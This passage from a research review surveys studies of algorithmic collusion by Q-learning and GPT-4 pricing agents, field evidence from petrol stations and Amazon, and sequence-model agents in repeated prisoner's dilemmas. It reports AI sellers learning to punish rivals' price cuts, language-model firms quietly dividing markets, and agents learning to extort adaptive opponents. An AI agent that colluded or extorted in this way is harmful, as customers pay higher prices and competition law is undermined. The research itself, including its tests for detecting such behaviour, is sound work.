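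Two more simulations support this explanation. When sellers picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise used the price with the best average, they ended at $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. When one seller copied the other's price, the pair ended between $0.65 and $0.80.

These sellers are trained on profit, but they make the same mistake as the sellers that fit a demand curve. Both attribute to their own price an effect that came partly from their rival's price. Whether prices rise depends on whether the rival's price varies independently, and training on profit instead of forecast error doesn't ensure that it does.

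### Q-learners that punish price cuts

The sellers of Hansen and colleagues neither see their rival's price nor plan ahead. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave their sellers both abilities. Each Q-learner observes the two prices from the previous period and keeps a separate estimate for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period, it updates one of them:

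Q(next) = (1 − α)Q + α × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the new situation)

The last term adds later profits, weighting each period's profit slightly less than the one before. The sellers choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time. In the main version, two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, offer similar products. The Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

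Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the difference between Nash and monopoly profit the sellers gained:

profit gain = (profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and was 85% at the combination examined most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. With two sellers, random demand lowered it to between 70% and 80%, and a large difference in costs lowered it to 71%.

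High profits alone don't show why the sellers refrain from undercutting each other, so after training, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back over several periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

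When the forced cut was small, both sellers dropped their prices below it in the next period. This response is more telling because nothing would make a system that was merely drifting back to its resting point move further away first, while expecting punishment would give a seller a reason to do so.

Punishment requires sellers to remember past prices and give weight to later profits, so Calvano and colleagues also tested removing each of these conditions. Sellers without a memory of past prices gained little more than the coarse price grid would explain. As sellers gave less weight to later profits, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, though it rose slightly again when they gave later profits almost no weight. The researchers suspect this small rise reflects the change in the effective speed of learning.

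### Is it a strategy or an accident of training?

In economics, collusion requires prices that stay high because undercutting would bring a costly response. A useful test is how much a seller could gain by changing its behaviour. In the closely examined experiment of Calvano and colleagues, sellers lost 0.2% on average by not playing the best reply, and both sellers were playing a best reply in about half the sessions. In the least noisy market of Hansen and colleagues, each seller earned only 81% of what it could have earned by setting the best price against its rival.

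For the two figures, Calvano and colleagues let the rival react as it had learned to, while Hansen and colleagues held the rival's prices fixed. Each comparison is right for its study, since the rival in the second doesn't observe price cuts and so can't retaliate deliberately.

The Q-learners' results have a practical weakness because the programs learn slowly. In the middle of the grid, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, but leave the time scale an open question. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but the program would then meet rivals that behave differently from those it had trained against.

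Baek and colleagues also object that sustained collusion depends on careful choices of what the sellers remember, how much weight they give future profits and how they explore. The grid is evidence against part of this objection, because profits were similar across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. Memory and the weight on future profits do matter, but in the direction that the theory of collusion predicts.

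The choice of learning method is a larger obstacle to generalising. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares sellers that update their profit estimate only for the price they charged with sellers that also calculate what every other price would have earned. When the sellers gave no weight to future profits, the first method could lead to prices close to the monopoly level, while the second led to competitive prices.

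The two-seller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the only possible prices are 0.75 and 1:

| Own price | Profit if the rival charges 0.75 | Profit if the rival charges 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

If the sellers have mostly changed prices together, each remembers earning 0.5 when it charged 1 and 0.469 when it charged 0.75, so it stays at 1. The memory of 0.469 is out of date because the rival no longer charges 0.75, but the seller won't correct it without trying that price again. A seller that calculates counterfactual profits finds that charging 0.75 would now earn 0.5625, so it switches. Its rival does the same, and both end up charging 0.75.

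To make this calculation, a seller needs to know how its sales depend on its own price and its rival's. The remedy for a profit-trained seller is therefore an accurate forecasting model that includes its rival. The stability theorems for Q-learning in games assume updates of this kind.

Asker and colleagues show that high prices can arise without any threat, so a high price from a Q-learner isn't by itself evidence of punishment. Their result doesn't overturn the evidence from the forced price cuts, because those tests showed the punishment directly. Other learning methods may avoid high prices. Baek and colleagues cite a proof that a class of methods including multiplicative weights converges to the Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition.

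### Language models that set prices

A language model can skip most of the slow trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. The prompt told each seller to maximise its long-run profit and gave it the market history and its own earlier notes. Over runs of 300 periods, the sellers reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although the prompt never suggested colluding.

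Small changes in the prompt's wording affected prices considerably. Prices were higher when the prompt warned against actions that would undermine profitability than when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Fish and colleagues also found evidence that the sellers kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. This behavior came from the prompt and earlier training, not from any reward in the experiment.

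Language models can also divide a market instead of raising a common price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which model-run firms sold several goods and remembered earlier rounds. The firms came to specialise in different goods without communicating.

High profits still don't show what caused them. The small models that Tran and Yu trained to trade earned more than the Nash profit in one market, but their orders did not depend on their rival's actions. Sellers that use the same model could also respond alike to the same news, which would make their experiments correlated again, as in the work of Hansen and colleagues. Wu and Zeevi cite recent theoretical work in which a shared AI model leads to prices above the competitive level in this way.

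### Evidence from real markets

Firms rarely reveal what software they use, so field studies have to infer it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. It identified likely adopters from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. Profit margins rose at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at local monopolies. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted.

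That pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting of petrol demand, which should have helped monopolists too. It suggests that the software affected competition. But the pattern is not enough to determine whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or were misestimating customer demand because their prices moved together. Both explanations require a competitor, and both are more plausible if the competitor also used software.

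Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of their mechanism in Amazon prices collected in 2014 and 2015. They compared the prices of the two most prominent sellers for each of 830 products, and the correlations clustered near 0 and near 1, as in the simulations. Products with the steadiest demand, judged by the flow of new customer reviews, had more strongly correlated prices. The two sellers' prices were also higher relative to those of other sellers.

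This evidence is suggestive at best, because the data include neither costs nor the sellers' algorithms, and a change in the wholesale price would also move both sellers' prices together. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which neither seller appeared to use an algorithm to follow competitors' prices, compared with 0.14 for pairs in which both did. Hansen and colleagues infer that price-following software doesn't explain the high correlations. Independent pricing programs, common costs or people setting prices by hand could still explain them.

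Baek and colleagues describe the field evidence on high algorithmic prices as growing, while Wu and Zeevi call it sparse. Both descriptions are fair. There are now several studies, but identifying the mechanism would require either experiments with real prices or access to the pricing programs.

### Different tests and different remedies

An authority with access to the software could force one program to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. If the rival retaliates and the cut loses money, the programs have learned to punish. If the rival hardly reacts and the cut is profitable, they have probably misestimated demand. In the two-seller example, when one seller cuts its price from 1 to 0.75 for one period, the other's sales fall from 0.5 to 0.375. This one observation barely changes a demand estimate based on hundreds of earlier periods.

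Sellers that misread demand need better information, which they can get by making small random price changes independently of each other or by including rivals' prices in their demand models. If Wu and Zeevi are right about the incentives, each firm would gain from doing so and might need only advice. But Hansen and colleagues warn that firms may jointly prefer to stay "willfully misspecified". Current antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements, and a firm can leave a variable out of its model without making one.

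Better information could make matters worse among sellers that have learned to punish price cuts, because they need to see a rival's price to retaliate. Results for memoryless Q-learners suggest the opposite remedy for such sellers, which is to stop them from reacting to rivals' recent prices. The two remedies can be compatible. Wu and Zeevi's well-informed sellers respond to the average of all their rivals' past prices, and a single cut moves that average too little to provoke retaliation.

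A ban on threats would still leave some high prices in place. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues study a market in which one seller commits to a no-regret learning algorithm and its rival then chooses prices to exploit it. Prices end up well above the competitive level as long as the rival comes close to maximising its profit. Neither seller has to punish the other, and the rival doesn't have to misread its market.

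## Sequence models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two sellers that keep prices high because each would answer a price cut with its own are cooperating at their customers' expense. The prisoner's dilemma reduces such situations to two moves. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives these points:

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
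|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. In a single round, defecting always earns a point more than cooperating, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn more if both cooperated. In a repeated game, cooperating can increase a player's total score if it makes the other player more likely to cooperate later.

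*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of agent trained in 100-round games with these payoffs. Both use a small sequence model, a neural network that processes a series of events in order. One kind learns from reward alone, while the other trains its network to predict and uses reward only when choosing a move.

### A predictor that leans toward reward

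The reward learner uses advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method. It estimates how many points will follow from each situation and makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the estimate.

The other method is predictive policy improvement (PPI). Its network learns to predict the next item in the record of a game, including the agent's observations, its rewards and its own moves. The training loss contains only prediction errors. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option. Let h be the history so far, p(a | h) the predicted probability of the agent's own move a, and Q(h, a) the average return in the simulations. The agent then plays a with probability

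π(a | h) = p(a | h) × e^(βQ(h, a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The number β sets how strongly the agent leans toward reward, and Weis and colleagues used 0.01.

Suppose the network predicts cooperation and defection with equal probability. In its simulations, cooperating now leads to 15 rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 15 points. Defecting earns 2 points, then nothing over 14 rounds of mutual defection. The tilt multiplies the odds of cooperating by e^(0.01 × 13), or about 1.14, which raises the probability from 50% to 53.2%.

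The researchers then train a new network on the games that the tilted agent played, and tilt the new network's predictions in the same way. If the gap stayed at 13 points and each network fitted only the latest games, the probability of cooperating would reach 98% after 30 phases, the number used in the experiment. PPI also trains each network on all the earlier games, which slows the change but makes training more stable.

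PPI is therefore a hybrid. A stop-gradient update on prediction error trains its weights, but reward affects its moves and so the data it learns from. It resembles the sellers that estimated demand and then calculated a price, except that it also predicts its own behaviour. PPI and A2C both pursue reward, in different ways, so comparing them does not test a pure predictor.

### Changing the opponents

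In the main version, each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew these at random between 0 and 1. The learners received no label identifying their opponent and had to work out whom they faced from the moves.

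Weis and colleagues tried two other versions. In one, they told each agent at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced a learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds.

| Opponents | A2C | PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| The same mixture, with opponents identified | Defection | Defection |
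| Other learners only | Defection | Defection |

The population and what the agents knew about it mattered more than the training signal. Either learner could cooperate or defect, depending on its opponents. The second row shows that variety among opponents was not enough on its own, since those agents met the same mixture of opponents.

In the last row, PPI's pretraining data changed along with its opponents. PPI normally starts from a network trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but here the researchers replaced those games with random sequences of moves, which could explain some of the effect. A2C has no such pretraining, so its result is better evidence that the opponents themselves matter. All of this evidence comes from one game and small networks.

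### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as the result of three steps, which they also tested separately.

An agent first learns to adapt by playing varied opponents. Suppose an opponent cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 20% of the time after it defects. Cooperating loses the agent 1 point now but gains it 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points on average in the next round, so the agent should cooperate. If those probabilities are 60% and 40%, cooperating gains only 0.4 points in the next round, so the agent should defect. PPI agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to tell such opponents apart and respond well within a single game. Their weights did not change during the game, so this was in-context learning, in which a network adapts using the history in its input.

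Another player can take advantage of an agent that adapts, using a strategy game theorists call extortion. Suppose the other player cooperates 70% of the time after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. The agent still gains by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate every round and earns 0.4 points per round on average. The other player earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 points, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation.

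When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 points per round and the PPI extorter about 0.9. Each extorter faced an adaptive agent trained by the same method as itself, so the A2C extorter may have earned more because it was more skilful or because its opponent was easier to extort.

When two extorters play each other, each has a reason to cooperate. In the example, the best reply to a player who returns 70% of cooperative moves is to cooperate every round. Training two PPI extorters against each other made them more cooperative, both within games and from one phase to the next. A2C extorters also became more cooperative at first, but with some seeds they later switched to defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this switch to unstable training.

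An agent that cooperates unconditionally gives its opponent a reason to defect, so cooperation needs some protection. The fixed strategies in the mixed pool provide some of it. Many of them return cooperation too rarely to be worth cooperating with, so a learner has to keep adapting. Partway through training in this pool, both kinds of learner tried to extort other learners early in a game and then cooperated more. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

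This account also explains why identifying the opponents led to defection. An agent that already knows whom it faces doesn't need to adapt during the game, so an extorter has nothing to exploit.

### Where predictions and play agree

PPI's predictions affect its moves, and its moves become training data for the next network. Weis and colleagues use "predictive equilibrium" for a state that this loop leaves unchanged. It is a performatively stable point for the whole group. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how well each network fits the games. The divergence is zero when the predicted probabilities exactly match the actual ones.

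They define three versions:

| Version | Requirement | Conditions that guarantee one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Local | No small change to an agent's weights improves its fit, with the data held fixed | The weights stay in a closed, bounded and convex region, and the slope of the loss changes continuously |
| Mixed | Each agent blends the predictions of several networks, and no other blend fits better | The weights stay in a closed and bounded region, and the divergence is finite and changes continuously |
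| Global | No other setting of an agent's weights fits better | The conditions for the mixed version, and a single network can reproduce any blend of two networks' predictions |

Without the last condition, the best-fitting network can change abruptly when the data change slightly, and a global equilibrium may not exist. Large networks can approximate almost any blend, so they come closer to meeting the condition. Like the early proof about published forecasts, these theorems prove that an equilibrium exists but not that training reaches it.

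A predictive equilibrium is perfect if the networks' predictions are exactly right. In that case p and π are equal, so the tilt must leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Every move the agent sometimes makes must therefore have the same estimated return. A move with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero whatever its return, because the tilt only multiplies probabilities.

Two agents that always defect, or two that always cooperate, are therefore at a perfect predictive equilibrium as long as they predict that they will. The concept can't explain why the mixed pool led to one outcome rather than the other.

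Real networks rarely assign a move a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have nearly the same effect. With a gap of 13 points in every phase, a move that starts with a one-in-a-million chance would need over 100 phases to reach a 50% chance, even if each network fitted only the latest games.

A perfect predictive equilibrium guarantees less than a Nash equilibrium. The agent's moves are the best response to some model that is right about every situation that occurs, but that model can be wrong about what would follow from moves the agent never makes. Weis and colleagues rely on this in their proof, which uses a model where every untried move brings the lowest possible reward.

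### When an agent's own move is evidence

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) introduced this weaker kind of equilibrium in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and call it a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their idealised agents keep a single set of beliefs about themselves and the rest of the world, so an agent's own move can change its beliefs about what others will do. If such an agent is certain that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, it keeps behaving the same way and never collects the evidence that would correct this belief.

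Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, in which all agents have the same assumptions about what would follow from moves they don't make. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective one, but the reverse is not true in either case.

Their main example is a one-round prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an agent. Suppose the agent assigns a tiny probability ε to both copies defecting and 1 − ε to both cooperating, which rules out different moves. It then expects its copy to make the same move it does, so under the payoffs above it expects 1 point from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Both copies therefore cooperate, and their predictions come true. This is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the Nash test holds the other player's move fixed.

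Agents that don't know they are copies can also learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent cares only about the current round and starts with some probability, say 10%, that its opponent is a copy. Both defect at first. Because they are copies, their moves always match, which makes each agent more confident that it faces a copy. They start cooperating once that probability passes one half. It never does if they also start with at least an 11% probability that the opponent is unrelated and always defects, because such an opponent would match their defections too.

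More generally, Meulemans and colleagues proved that in repeated games where everyone sees all moves, such agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their starting beliefs give some weight to the truth. Those beliefs can still determine whether the equilibrium is cooperative.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. These agents follow evidential decision theory, which evaluates a move by what it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the move causes, and recommends defecting against a copy.

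### A predictor that acts out its predictions

If β is zero, the tilt disappears and PPI becomes a pure predictor that plays each move as often as it expects to. Weis and colleagues report no runs of this kind, but the outcome follows from the formula. If the network predicts that it will cooperate in 30% of rounds, it does so, and the next training data match the prediction. In the straight-line model, this feedback has a slope of exactly 1, so every forecast the network makes of its own behaviour is a fixed point. Apart from random drift, retraining would then preserve the behaviour in the original data, whether or not it earned points.

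Such a predictor can also draw false conclusions from its own moves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

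Now the model chooses a box itself by sampling from its predictions. It picks each box half the time, so it finds the prize half the time. But in its training data, the expert knew the prize's location and always chose the correct box. The model treats its own random choice as evidence of the same knowledge, so it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it chooses.

Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own action as an intervention. The model may still use the results of its action as evidence, but the action itself must not change its beliefs about anything that came before it. The probability that the prize is in the chosen box then stays at one half until the box is opened.

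They also tested a game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, pulling each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 first. Its probability that lever 3 is the best starts at 20% and changes as follows:

| Result of the pull | Action treated as evidence | Action treated as an intervention |
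|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

When the model treats its own choice of lever 3 as evidence, it becomes more confident that lever 3 is best, even if the lever gives no reward. This happens because the expert is six times as likely to choose the best lever as any other, which outweighs the bad result. In three runs of 20 pulls with this error, the model settled on the best lever once and on a wrong lever twice. In three runs where it treated its actions as interventions, it mostly pulled the best lever by the end. With only three runs of each kind, these results only illustrate the problem.

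The same error could occur in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the training games were played by people who knew whether their partners were trustworthy, and half the partners were. These people cooperated with trustworthy partners 90% of the time and with the others 10%. If a model trained on these games happens to cooperate, the probability it assigns to its partner being trustworthy rises from 50% to 90%, even though its own move is not evidence about the partner.

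Ortega and colleagues therefore want an agent to ignore the kind of evidence that Meulemans and colleagues want it to use. Their examples differ in whether the correlation still holds when the model makes the choice. A copy's move still matches the agent's move because the same program produces both. The expert's choice matched the prize's location only because the expert knew where it was.

### Learning from its own moves

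Ortega and colleagues propose building the correction into training by having the model choose an action before the expert reveals what it would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action, while the game continues from the model's own action. This requires an expert available during training. Recorded games generally aren't enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently.

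The problem is smaller when the model can see most of what the expert saw. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that the false inferences also disappear if a model trains repeatedly on its own actions and their results. In the example with the boxes, half of the new records would contain a frog, so the model would learn that its choice reveals nothing about what the box contains. If the engineers kept an equal number of the expert's records in the data, the model would still give the prize a 75% probability.

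Ortega and colleagues, by contrast, warn that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its errors. The two claims are compatible because the records in the proof include the world's responses, while text that a model only generated lacks this feedback.

Douglas and colleagues found a related problem in models that imitate successful players. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Only a third of the random players who win started with a diamond, because most players who start with a diamond pick a heart later and lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time, although after a first diamond it would always pick two more and win. If it is repeatedly retrained to imitate the winners among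 its own games, the share rises to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9.

This process uses reward to select winning games, so the model is a hybrid like PPI. PPI has a similar weakness, because it simulates its own future moves with its current predictions and may undervalue a move that leads to reward only if it plays well later.

Some language models also repeat what is in their context. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a history of button presses and rewards in which one button could appear up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. A model with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time. The researchers suggest that this behavior comes from supervised pretraining. They generated the histories at random, however, so copying could explain the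 result without any false inference about hidden knowledge.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect with models' own outputs. Errors in a model's earlier answers led to further errors, and removing older turns from the context improved performance. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect did not depend on model size but disappeared when models reasoned before answering.
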